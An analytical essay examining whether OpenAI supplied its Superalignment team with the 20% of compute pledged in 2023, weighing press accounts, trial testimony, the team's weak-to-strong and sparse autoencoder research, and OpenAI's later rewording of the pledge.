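Sutskever and Leike both announced in mid-May 2024 that they were leaving. On 17 May, Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024), an online log of that week's events, reproduced several of them. In one, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over "the past few months". "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," he added, and the team was finding it more and more difficult to do its research, which he called crucial.

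This careful statement is the only one about the team's compute that one of its leaders made under his own name at the time. Leike wrote that the team "sometimes" struggled during "the past few months", not throughout the period since July 2023. He gave no percentage and did not mention the pledge, though he had co-written it.

Gizmodo (2024) wrote that Leike had described the team as "struggling to get enough compute for crucial research", omitting his qualifier "sometimes".

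Leike may have chosen the word "sometimes" because it was accurate. A team with a very small share of a company's compute can run short only when it wants to run something large. Most of the Superalignment team's early work was small, so "sometimes" is compatible with even the lowest estimates of what the team received. Leike may also have softened his criticism, since OpenAI's exit terms gave departing staff a strong financial reason not to criticise the company.

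Compute was one of several complaints Leike made. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its "core priorities", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought much more of the company's effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and the effects of AI on society. Much of that work lay outside the Superalignment team, so he might have left even if the team had received the full 20%.

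### The end of the team

On the day of Leike's posts, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Kahn later reported that OpenAI had told the remaining members it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Gizmodo, citing WIRED, wrote that John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models.

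Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that OpenAI described the change as integrating the team's work more closely with its other research, and said this had begun "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI had started to break up the team before the departures of the team's leaders became public. The company may then have had an ordinary reason to refuse the team's last requests, since managers rarely give new resources to a group they are about to merge with others, but this would explain only a few weeks of a ten-month shortage.

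Some of the research continued after the reorganisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some of the team's members had moved to groups where they could work on similar projects. Those projects presumably used some compute, which would count if the pledge covered all work on the problem, not just the team's. Nobody has reported how much they used, and every published estimate of the team's compute predates the reorganisation. Schulman left OpenAI within three months of the reorganisation, and Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16 during 2024.

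### From "often denied" to 1% or 2%

Three news organisations published anonymous accounts of the shortage. TechCrunch published first, within about a day of Leike's posts, and relied on one person from the team. This person said that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its compute but often denied requests for a fraction of that amount, which stopped the team from doing its work. The announcement didn't promise the compute to the team itself, or promise a share of all OpenAI's compute, so the source described a broader pledge than the one OpenAI published. That difference doesn't affect the source's account of the refusals.

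Kahn's article in Fortune followed on 21 May, citing a half-dozen sources "familiar with" the team's work. That description could cover team members, colleagues in other groups and managers who saw the budgets. All of the sources confirmed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, which makes this the best-supported claim in the affair. None of them gave a figure in the article for what the team did receive.

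The New Yorker published its estimate of 1% to 2% two years later, in Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman. Mowshowitz reproduced much of the passage about the team in a commentary, and Tech Brew published a brief summary. The estimate is probably the right order of magnitude, since it comes from four people and agrees with what Kahn's sources said. It is less certain than the claim that the team received far less than 20%, because nobody has published how it was calculated or which months it covers.

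One researcher said that most of the team's compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster. Tech Brew shortened this to "on the oldest hardware", leaving out "most". One person's account is weaker evidence than four, but someone who ran experiments on a cluster would know which one it was. There could also be an innocent reason for the arrangement, since companies need their newest chips to train their largest models, and older ones are good enough for many small experiments.

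The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, and in Mowshowitz's extract its denial comes directly after that claim and seems to apply only to it. The extract contains no denial of the 1% to 2% figure or the remark about old chips. The researchers could see which machines they had but were less able to know why. OpenAI's managers knew the reason and had an interest in making it look good.

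### What Murati is said to have told Leike

The New Yorker also reported that when Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said this, it is the closest thing on record to an admission by a senior executive. Murati took part in decisions about the team's compute, so her remark would mean that at least one of the people responsible considered the pledge unrealistic while OpenAI was still using it to describe its plans.

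The evidence for the remark is thin. Mowshowitz's extract paraphrases it without giving a date or a source. Leike and Murati are the obvious possible sources, and Leike spoke to the magazine on the record about the team, but the extract doesn't attribute the account of this conversation to him. The paraphrase also leaves unclear whether Murati meant that OpenAI could never have spared a fifth of its compute, or that it could not do so in the year when ChatGPT's users were taking up so much of it.

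The first meaning is hard to reconcile with Leike's 2023 explanation of the 20% figure, which implied that OpenAI could spare that much compute. Either OpenAI's leaders had not checked whether it could, or they disagreed with one another, or Murati changed her mind as demand for chips grew. OpenAI's spending figures for 2024 suggest that setting aside a fifth would have been difficult but possible.

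Mowshowitz thought the worst part was that OpenAI had come up with the promise itself, people had acted on it, and an executive then told them it was never realistic. The magazine's account of how the team began supports his point that the idea was OpenAI's own. In meetings in the spring of 2023, Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize and argued for creating an in-house team instead.

Leike told the New Yorker, "It was a pretty effective retention tool." In the extract, the remark follows a description of the team and the pledge, so "it" could mean either or both. Leike was saying that the plan persuaded people to stay at OpenAI. He did not say that Altman had created it for that purpose, and a sincere plan would have had the same effect. Still, the remark means that some researchers may have made career decisions because of the promise. By the time of the remark, Leike had worked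 at Anthropic for nearly two years and had less reason to be tactful than in May 2024.

Mowshowitz put the episode under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake", which goes beyond the evidence in the extract, because a company can make a promise sincerely and abandon it when it becomes expensive. Mowshowitz, who is very critical of Altman, also described the magazine's article as mostly fair but written in a style that tends to make events look suspicious.

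### Before or after November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part and left the board. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute grew worse after these events. One source disagreed, saying the problems had existed from the beginning.

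The five attributed this to Sutskever's absence. They said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence inside OpenAI to argue successfully for its compute. After Altman's return he no longer worked with the team, which left Leike to negotiate alone. Some press reports said Sutskever was still leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to its work and no part in directing it.

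The two accounts are compatible, because a shortage can begin in July and get worse in November. All six sources said that the team never received anything close to 20%, even when Sutskever was chief scientist, a board member and co-leader of the team. His influence may have improved the team's position, but it did not get OpenAI to keep its pledge. On that point, the lone source's version follows from what the other five said.

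Leike's reference in May 2024 to the "past few months" fits a decline that began in the winter, as does the budget calendar. The board crisis came halfway through a quarter, so it could have immediately affected decisions about flex requests, but could have affected the regular budget only from January.

The team's compute shortage may have had causes other than the loss of Sutskever. In the summer of 2023, the team had nothing ready to run at scale, so it could have received far less than the pledged 20% without noticing much of a shortage. By December it had published a paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one and had more ambitious experiments in mind, so its needs may have outgrown its allocation. Demand from the rest of the company was also rising quickly. A researcher could not have told from a refused request which cause was responsible.

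Sutskever's later testimony complicates some people's suspicion that OpenAI's leaders were punishing his side. He testified in October 2025 in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against OpenAI. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that before the board fired Altman, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for its independent directors, accusing Altman of lying. Sutskever testified that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He also confirmed that he had suggested the board might want to speak to McGrew.

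Kahn's sources connected two executives with the refusals, Murati and McGrew. In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever saw one as an ally in his case against Altman and the other as a useful witness, so describing them as Altman loyalists settling a score would be too simple. They may have treated the team differently once Altman was back, or they may have been passing on other people's decisions.

The break in November was also less sudden than it looked from outside. Sutskever confirmed at the trial in May 2026 that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so he was already considering it when OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and put him in charge. His relations with Altman are unlikely to have been good during the months that the five sources remembered as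 better.

In comments under the log of the resignations, readers argued over whether the team had been for show from the start. One thought the team was a compromise between rival factions at OpenAI and lost its resources when the safety faction lost power. On this view, OpenAI might have kept the pledge if the board had won. The team's allocation was already low before November, which counts against that theory but does not rule it out, because a company that meant to increase the allocation slowly would also have started low.

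### Former staff who said less

Several people who might have known more about the team's compute have spoken publicly about OpenAI without giving a figure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was on the team during a two-year leave from academia. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* (2024) that it was fair for outsiders to ask what fraction of compute a company should set aside for alignment, and that he did not know the answer. He did not say how much the team had received.

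Aaronson was unusually free to talk. He told a reader that, as far as he knew, he was under no non-disparagement agreement, and as a temporary contractor he had no equity to lose. But his work was mostly theoretical or about watermarking, which makes a chatbot's text identifiable, so he may never have needed many GPUs.

Aaronson wrote that in two years at OpenAI he had never come across a "smoke-filled room" where leaders laughed at people who took safety seriously. He had also talked to many of those who left, and said their view of the leadership was probably closer to his own than to that of a commenter who suspected cynicism. He admitted that he mostly dealt with colleagues who worked on safety, but his account is still a reason to doubt that the pledge was a deliberate fraud. It has little bearing on how much compute the team got, because sincere managers also give scarce chips to whatever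 seems most urgent.

Kokotajlo gave up on OpenAI in April 2024 and has criticised it more openly than most. He told Goldman that people who focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized" and that his own concerns had begun before the board crisis. His timeline resembles the lone source's, but he was talking about the company's culture and did not discuss the team's compute in the interview. He also said he had no access to what was happening behind the scenes.

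Leopold Aschenbrenner, a co-author of the team's December 2023 paper, had also left by May 2024. Neither Kahn's article nor the New Yorker passage names him as a source on compute. He could be one of the unnamed sources in either, but so could almost anyone else who was on the team.

### The Musk trial

Several of the people involved testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the trial, held in the spring of 2026, as dealing at length with whether either Musk or Altman could be trusted to put safety before money and control. The team's former leader and the executive who had reportedly refused its requests both testified, but press accounts of their testimony give no figure for the team's compute.

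Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). In the same testimony, he defended OpenAI's need for a profit-making arm, saying that without funding "there is no big computer". When a lawyer asked him in the 2025 deposition why he had left, he said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He didn't mention a shortage of compute, and nobody asked him about one in the published portion of the transcript.

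Although he gave damaging testimony about OpenAI's chief executive, he had financial reasons to protect the company. He told the court that he still owned a stake in it worth about $7 billion, and he had said in the deposition that the company was probably paying his legal fees. That he didn't volunteer a complaint about GPUs is therefore weak evidence that he had none.

In recorded testimony about Altman's honesty, Murati said he told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos" among the executives, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The coverage of her testimony does not mention her reported conversation with Leike, though it would have been an obvious subject for questions.

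Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another OpenAI safety team, came closest to the subject in her testimony. She said the company became less focused on research and more on products while she was there, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. When a lawyer asked whether developing AI required massive amounts of compute, she agreed that commercial products did, but said that compute was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The Superalignment team had started from nearly the opposite belief, so her answer doesn't show how much compute that team needed.

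According to the report of her testimony, Campbell also learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team, but OpenAI had disbanded it about seven months earlier. Campbell may have misremembered, or the reporter may have conflated two events.

The jury's advisory verdict favored OpenAI, and the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The case concerned what Musk had been promised as a donor and whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the result has no bearing on whether the company gave the Superalignment team the compute it had pledged.

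### The exit agreements

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI, or both. Employees received part of their pay as equity, which for many was worth a great deal. OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. If they broke the agreement or acknowledged that it existed, OpenAI could take back equity they had already earned. The company told staff that they would also lose this equity if they refused to sign.

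The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox the week the team's leaders left. OpenAI then said that it would not strip people of equity for refusing to sign. Altman wrote on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He added that OpenAI was already correcting its paperwork and that worried former employees could contact him. According to the log of the resignations, this response missed the main objection, which was that a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out.

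Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, stated in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the agreements and how involved he was in them (Fortune, 2025). The declaration accompanied a brief in the Musk case that the judge declined to accept, so the court did not test it.

These terms probably weakened the public evidence against OpenAI. A former team member who knew the team's budget had to weigh speaking out against the risk of losing a large part of their savings. Many would have said nothing, and others would have chosen mild words. The silence of most former members is therefore not a sign that the team had enough compute.

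Anonymity also makes these accounts less reliable. Sources who will never have to defend their words in public can exaggerate with little risk, and readers cannot check whether they saw a budget or heard about it secondhand. Reporters also hear disproportionately from people with grievances. A researcher who was satisfied with the team's compute had little reason to contact Fortune in May 2024.

The agreements forbade criticism but not praise, so a former member who thought OpenAI had kept its promise could have said so by name without risking any equity. None of these accounts includes such a person, which counts against OpenAI. Only one of Kahn's sources disagreed with the others, and that person said the shortage had gone on for longer.

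### How many witnesses there were

TechCrunch had one source, Kahn about six, and the New Yorker four for its estimate, but some of these may be the same people. There would be about eleven sources if none overlapped, a large number for a team of about 25, and about six if everyone who talked to TechCrunch and the New Yorker also talked to Kahn. Leike could be one of the unnamed sources in any of the three, in which case his public remarks would not be separate evidence.

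The number of people also matters less than how they knew. A researcher can see how many chips the team has, but calculating a percentage also requires the company's total, which OpenAI did not publish. Leike, an executive, may have known the total, as may Sutskever, McGrew and Murati. The researchers probably learned it from someone else. The four people who said 1% to 2% may all have been repeating one calculation, perhaps a good one, that had circulated within the team.

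The figure may already have been circulating in 2024. That year, one of Kahn's sources complained that OpenAI never explained how to count the 20%, and gave the example of a schedule that started at "1% or 2%" a year. The source was illustrating how the company might interpret its promise, not reporting what it had supplied. The New Yorker's sources later gave the same range. This may be a coincidence, or Kahn's source may have thought of the example because the team was getting about that much.

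In his memo to the board, Sutskever relied on what Murati had told him about events involving other people, without checking with them. In his deposition he drew a lesson from this, stressing the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and calling secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". The same caution applies to the 1% to 2% estimate. The reports of refusals are more reliable, because members of the team would have experienced those refusals directly.

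The reported shortfall is so large that moderate errors in the figures would make little difference. Even if the true share was three times the top of the reported range, the team would have had only 6% of the company's compute. For the team to have received 20%, all of Kahn's sources would have to be badly wrong, in the same direction, about something central to their work. There is much less evidence for the claims about the old chips, the reasons for the refusals and Murati's remark, and any one of these could have come from a single mistaken or resentful source.

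### The missing records

No document about the team's compute has become public, although much else has. The New Yorker drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, according to Tech Brew, but its estimate of the team's compute comes from interviews in the extract Mowshowitz quotes. The trial produced private messages, emails and entries from Brockman's journal, but no compute budget.

The quarterly budgets from July 2023 to June 2024 would be the most useful, because they would show the team's share of compute, whether it fell after the board crisis, and which groups gained. A list of flex requests would show how often OpenAI refused the Superalignment team compared with others, and what reasons managers gave. Usage logs from the clusters would show which chips the team ran on and whether it left any of its allocation idle.

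Internal messages could show whether anyone at OpenAI had worked out in the summer of 2023 what 20% would mean in chips and when the team would get them. If someone had, the later shortage would look like a plan that failed or that the company dropped. Kahn's source said the team never received any such definition. If OpenAI's executives never wrote one for themselves either, they had no target to compare the team's budget with when they rejected its requests.

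## What the shortage meant for the research

How much the compute shortage limited the Superalignment team depends on what its researchers wanted to run. Their best-known experiment needed few chips, but the chips they had limited a later project.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The team published its main experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in December 2023. Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise models much smarter than they are, so the researchers used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the smarter system. They tested whether a large model trained on a small model's faulty answers would learn the faults too or do better than the small model. They had some reason to expect it would do better, because a large model has already learned a great deal in its original training and the small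 model may only need to show it which task to do.

Each experiment had three steps. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label a new set of examples, mistakes included. They trained a large model on those labels. Then they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. From the three scores they calculated the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

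PGR = (large model's score with the weak teacher − small model's score) ÷ (large model's score with correct answers − small model's score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the questions right, the large model gets 70% after learning from it, and the large model would get 80% after learning from correct answers. The PGR is 0.5, because the large model closed half of the gap between 60% and 80%. A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than the small one, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have after learning from correct answers.

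All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on three tasks. The first was answering 22 sets of two-choice language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense, and the second was finding the best next move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling, which here meant predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer. RLHF gets its training signal from such predictions, so this task was the closest to how OpenAI aligned its products.

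| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | With the best method for that task |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions (GPT-4 taught by a model at the level of GPT-2) | about half | nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | from almost nothing to over 40%, depending on the models | higher, especially for the largest students |
| Reward modelling | about 10%, and almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 percentage points more |

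The best method for the language questions was to reward the large model for keeping its own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's. For chess, the best method was a chain of models, each teaching a somewhat larger one, which was a small-scale version of the team's plan to have each generation of AI align the next. In early tests, the chain helped only slightly with language questions and not at all with reward modelling. The researchers had more success with reward modelling when they first trained the large model on the text of the conversations, without people's preferences.

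The poor result on reward modelling matters most, because RLHF depends on that step. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work badly on superhuman models without new techniques. Even the better results may be too optimistic. GPT-4's original training data probably included human answers to similar questions, but there will be no superhuman answers to train a future model on. That model may also be better at predicting its human supervisors' mistakes, and therefore at copying them, than GPT-4 was at predicting the mistakes of the small model that supervised it.

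Other researchers have since developed training methods and theory, which the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) covers. One theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the quality of the weak teacher and to training the student too long on the teacher's labels.

### A cheap experiment with expensive sequels

Burns and colleagues listed low cost as an advantage of their approach, which works with any pair of models and does not require expensive state-of-the-art ones. All the main experiments used fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on a small dataset. For chess, each model trained on 50,000 puzzles. The paper lists ten primary authors from a team of about 25, so the project probably used a much larger share of the team's staff than of its promised compute.

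Some of the next steps would have needed more compute. The researchers had measured how well a reward model predicted people's preferences, but had not used it to train a chatbot. They wanted to test whether it would stay accurate during training, which tends to push a chatbot toward answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. They also wanted to move from two-way choices to tasks with long, complicated answers. Both steps would have required generating large amounts of text with big models.

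The follow-up needing the most compute would have dealt with the human answers to test questions in GPT-4's training data. A direct approach is to train a new large model from scratch on text without those answers, which could have occupied thousands of chips. Burns and colleagues instead tried a substitute with image models that needed far less compute. They took a newer model that had learned from unlabeled pictures and trained it on labels produced by AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The newer model did much better than AlexNet. The experiment was a sensible first check, and they might have chosen it even with plenty of compute.

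### Sixteen million features

The team's interpretability researchers worked on a problem that needed more compute. Their 2023 explanations of GPT-2's neurons were mostly poor. Leike told AXRP that this was partly because a single neuron often represents several unrelated concepts, and a single concept is spread over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to separate these concepts. It takes the model's internal state at one point in its processing and rewrites it as a combination of a few "latents", or candidate features, from a very long list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the original state. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) directly controlled how many latents were used by keeping only the strongest few each time and setting the rest to zero.

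"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" was published in June 2024, the month after OpenAI dissolved the team. Its acknowledgments thank a colleague for supporting the work after Sutskever and Leike left. The largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's internal states from 40 billion tokens, or fragments of text. It was too big for one GPU, so the researchers split it into 512 parts.

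Some of the latents responded to the same concept in several languages, or to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. Only 7% were "dead", meaning they had stopped responding to anything. Anthropic had recently trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. OpenAI's was smaller but had more working latents, so the team was not obviously behind Anthropic in the scale of this work.

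The autoencoder still missed much of what GPT-4 was doing. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's internal state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. Many latents also responded to a mixture of things. The researchers thought better techniques and greater scale might solve this problem.

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues wrote that "compute constraints" had kept them from training the largest autoencoder until it stopped improving. Using GPT-4 to check whether an explanation of a latent was too broad also took too much compute, so they relied on a less demanding method that matches patterns of words. They thus stated directly that more compute would have allowed particular experiments. Their statements do not show that OpenAI refused a request, and researchers with generous budgets also run out of compute.

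The compute needed for training rises steeply with the number of latents. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of latents to the power of 0.65. The compute per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of latents, so the total grows as that number to the power of about 1.65. Doubling the latents would then take about three times as much compute, and ten times as many latents would take about 45 times as much. Gao and colleagues warned that the trend in tokens must break down at some point, but it suggests that this one project could have used far more compute.

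Training the autoencoder may also have taken a large share of the team's chips. Splitting it into 512 parts suggests that at least 512 GPUs were running together. Based on the estimates of OpenAI's total compute, the team's reported 1% to 2% was equivalent to about 1,000 to 2,000 H100s on average. If the GPUs were H100s and the run took place while the team existed, it would have used between a quarter and a half of the team's compute, but only 2.5% of the compute OpenAI had pledged.

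### Whether compute was the bottleneck

One of the people who spoke to Kahn said the shortage had "stymied the team's more ambitious ideas". The claim is plausible, since the team's plan relied heavily on scale and the autoencoder was very large. But the article includes no examples from the source, and ambitious ideas can fail for many reasons besides a lack of chips.

The team would have struggled to use the full 20%, equivalent to about 20,600 H100s. Divided among 25 people, that is more than 800 each, running continuously, compared with 40 to 80 each at the reported share. A small group can keep thousands of chips busy by training one very large model, but would find that hard with the short fine-tuning runs of the weak-to-strong experiment. Leike told 80,000 Hours that his researchers should always be running lots of small experiments, although he also expected the engineers to set up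 big training runs on GPT-4.

Leike planned to do most of the scaling after mid-2025. He told AXRP that by then the remaining work should be overwhelmingly engineering. OpenAI dissolved the team more than a year before that date. Leike also thought the team's method of automated interpretability at the time was not quite right, so running it on more neurons would mostly have produced more poor explanations.

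The plan would have used the most compute to run many copies of an automated researcher, but this was impossible at the time because GPT-4 was not good enough. Automated research has since begun to become possible. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents found training methods that reduced ten common problems, including deception and flattery. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had practised on. OpenAI had pledged enough compute for this kind of work about three years before it became practical.

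The team may have been shorter of people than of chips. It ended up smaller than Leike had expected. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which he later wrote with Wen, Qiu and others, says that progress in alignment is "bottlenecked by human researchers" because the group had far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had worked on the 2023 experiment at OpenAI, was also a co-author. The paper describes Anthropic in 2026, where the supply of chips may have been very different, so it is only weak evidence about OpenAI in 2023.

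That study is the $18,000 experiment in which automated researchers worked on the weak-to-strong problem. At $2 an hour for an H100, $18,000 would have paid for less than half an hour of the pledged fifth, or less than nine hours of the team's reported share. Wen and colleagues kept each fine-tuning run under two hours by choosing small models. OpenAI's team could therefore have done a great deal of useful work on its central problem with little hardware, although in 2023 people would have had to do what the automated researchers did.

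But the results on small models were incomplete. Anthropic reported that the automated researchers' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics, but only 47% on coding. When the researchers tried one of their top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They tried only one idea and thought their way of scoring answers might be at fault. Finding out would take more experiments on large models, and those experiments are the hardest to run for a team with too few chips. Without such experiments, the team can't tell which of the ideas that work on small models also work on large ones.

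On this evidence, the Superalignment team could probably have used several times the compute it had, but not the full 20% during its first ten months. It therefore probably lost less research than one would expect from the gap between 2% and 20%. The refusals may still have done harm, because a few thousand more chips at the right moment could have made a large experiment possible.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say which experiments the shortage prevented, because no list of the refused projects is public. Even a complete list would omit projects that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

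## OpenAI's replies and how they compare with the 2023 text

For more than ten weeks after Leike complained about compute, OpenAI's known public replies did not mention it. The company then addressed the pledge in a letter to five US senators, but described a promise with a broader purpose than the 2023 pledge and no end date.

### Two posts in May 2024

Altman first replied that he was very sad to see Leike leave and that "he's right we have a lot more to do", and he promised a longer post within days. That post, which he wrote with Brockman, appeared on Saturday 18 May.

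Brockman's post, reproduced in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, mostly describes what OpenAI had already done. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had called for international governance of AGI before such calls were popular, and that its teams had done a great deal of work to release GPT-4 safely. They also mentioned the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for matching its safety work to the risks of each new model. They promised rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", and accepted that safety might delay some releases. They did not mention compute, the 20% or the Superalignment team.

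Leike's complaint about compute therefore went unanswered. Altman had agreed with him in general terms, and neither executive denied that the team had struggled to get chips.

Kahn was only partly right to interpret the post as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing models already in development. Altman and Brockman emphasised testing, but they also listed scalable oversight, one of the team's main research areas, among the hard problems OpenAI had to solve. They wrote that the company would "keep doing safety research targeting different timescales", but did not say what resources the longer-term research would get.

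Much of the safety work that OpenAI described in its replies, such as monitoring ChatGPT for abuse, was work it had listed separately from superintelligence alignment in 2023. OpenAI did not claim in the replies that this work counted towards the 20%.

OpenAI also said it was redistributing the disbanded team's work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). This was an obvious time to explain whether the compute would be redistributed with the work, but the joint post did not address this.

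Kahn's article came out three days after the post, and OpenAI had not responded to his request for comment. That proves little, because companies ignore many such requests and OpenAI was already dealing with two other controversies that week, over its exit agreements and over a ChatGPT voice that resembled the actress Scarlett Johansson's. But OpenAI could have given its later defence in one sentence, and doing so would have challenged the article's main claim. If OpenAI's managers had always thought the pledge covered the whole company, it is a little odd that none of them told Fortune.

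### The senators' question

On 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King sent Altman twelve questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices and asked for answers by 13 August. They wrote that the public needed to be able to trust the company, including "its fidelity to its public promises".

Their first question in the letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked OpenAI to describe the steps it had taken or would take, and if not, to give the percentage it was actually dedicating to AI safety research.

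The senators cited both the 2023 announcement and Kahn's article in a footnote, but changed OpenAI's wording. They left out "secured to date", which made the pledge sound like a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. They also replaced "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety", a much broader category, so more kinds of work would count toward the pledge.

The senators asked for a percentage only if OpenAI was not going to keep the pledge. By answering yes, the company could avoid giving a number, though it would still have to describe the steps it was taking to keep the pledge.

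The Decoder reported that OpenAI published several statements on X soon afterwards, possibly in response to the letter. They mentioned a new safety committee, the Preparedness Framework, the company's five levels of progress towards AGI and its revision of the exit agreements. The Decoder's summary does not mention compute.

### What Kwon and Altman wrote

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the senators on 31 July, nearly two weeks before the deadline. He wrote that OpenAI had promised the previous July to give AI safety "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" over several years. He said that the promise "was always intended" to cover safety work throughout the company rather than a single team, and that OpenAI was still upholding it.

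Altman repeated the message on X on 1 August, writing that, "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company". Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces the post.

| | OpenAI, July 2023 | Senators, July 2024 | Kwon, July 2024 | Altman, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
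| Share | 20% | 20% | at least 20% | at least 20% |
| Of what | compute "secured to date" | "its computing resources" | resources "we had secured" | "the computing resources" |
| For what | "superintelligence alignment" | "research on AI safety" | "AI safety" | "safety efforts" |
| By whom | a new team, with "many teams" expected to contribute | not specified | teams across the company | "the entire company" |
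| When | "over the next four years" | not specified | "a multi-year period" | not specified |

The 2024 versions are stronger than the original in one respect, because "at least" makes 20% a minimum. But as long as OpenAI published no figures, the public could not check whether it met that minimum.

Kwon's "had secured" refers to July 2023, so he was describing a fixed amount, as the announcement did, and not a share of OpenAI's growing total. But he did not tell the senators that they had described a much larger promise in their question. Altman left out "we had secured", so his readers could not tell which computing resources he meant. NDTV reported that OpenAI would uphold its promise to allocate "20% of its computing resources", which most people would take to mean a fifth of everything.

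Kwon's version also replaces "four years" with "a multi-year period". The 2023 promise expires in July 2027, after which anyone with the figures can say whether OpenAI kept it. Kwon's version has no end date, so OpenAI could always say that it needed more time.

Kwon told the senators that OpenAI was keeping its promise, but in his passage on the pledge he gave no percentage and described no steps towards the 20%. Elsewhere in the letter he mentioned that the new Safety and Security Committee was reviewing OpenAI's processes, which may improve safety but does not require much compute.

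### Whether it was "always intended"

Part of Kwon's claim about what OpenAI had meant a year earlier is well supported. Leike described the compute as being for the problem of aligning superintelligence in his 2023 interviews with 80,000 Hours and AXRP. Those interviews took place well before anyone accused OpenAI of breaking the promise, so Kwon did not invent the idea that other teams could use the compute.

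The same interviews are evidence against the rest of the claim. Leike said the pledge covered other teams only if they were working on superintelligence alignment, and he treated the safety of current products as separate. Nobody has produced a 2023 statement in which someone at OpenAI applied the 20% to safety in general.

OpenAI's leaders may have privately understood the pledge more broadly than Leike and Sutskever did. The announcement named only those two as authors, and both had left OpenAI by the time Kwon wrote to the senators. But OpenAI published the announcement under its own name, and applicants, journalists and senators could rely only on what it had published.

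The senators' question used the phrase "AI safety", which may explain why Kwon used it too. But he changed another part of their wording, restoring the limit to compute that OpenAI "had secured", which made the promise smaller. He left the broader purpose of AI safety, which made the promise easier to keep. Altman also used the broader purpose in his post, where he was not answering the senators' question.

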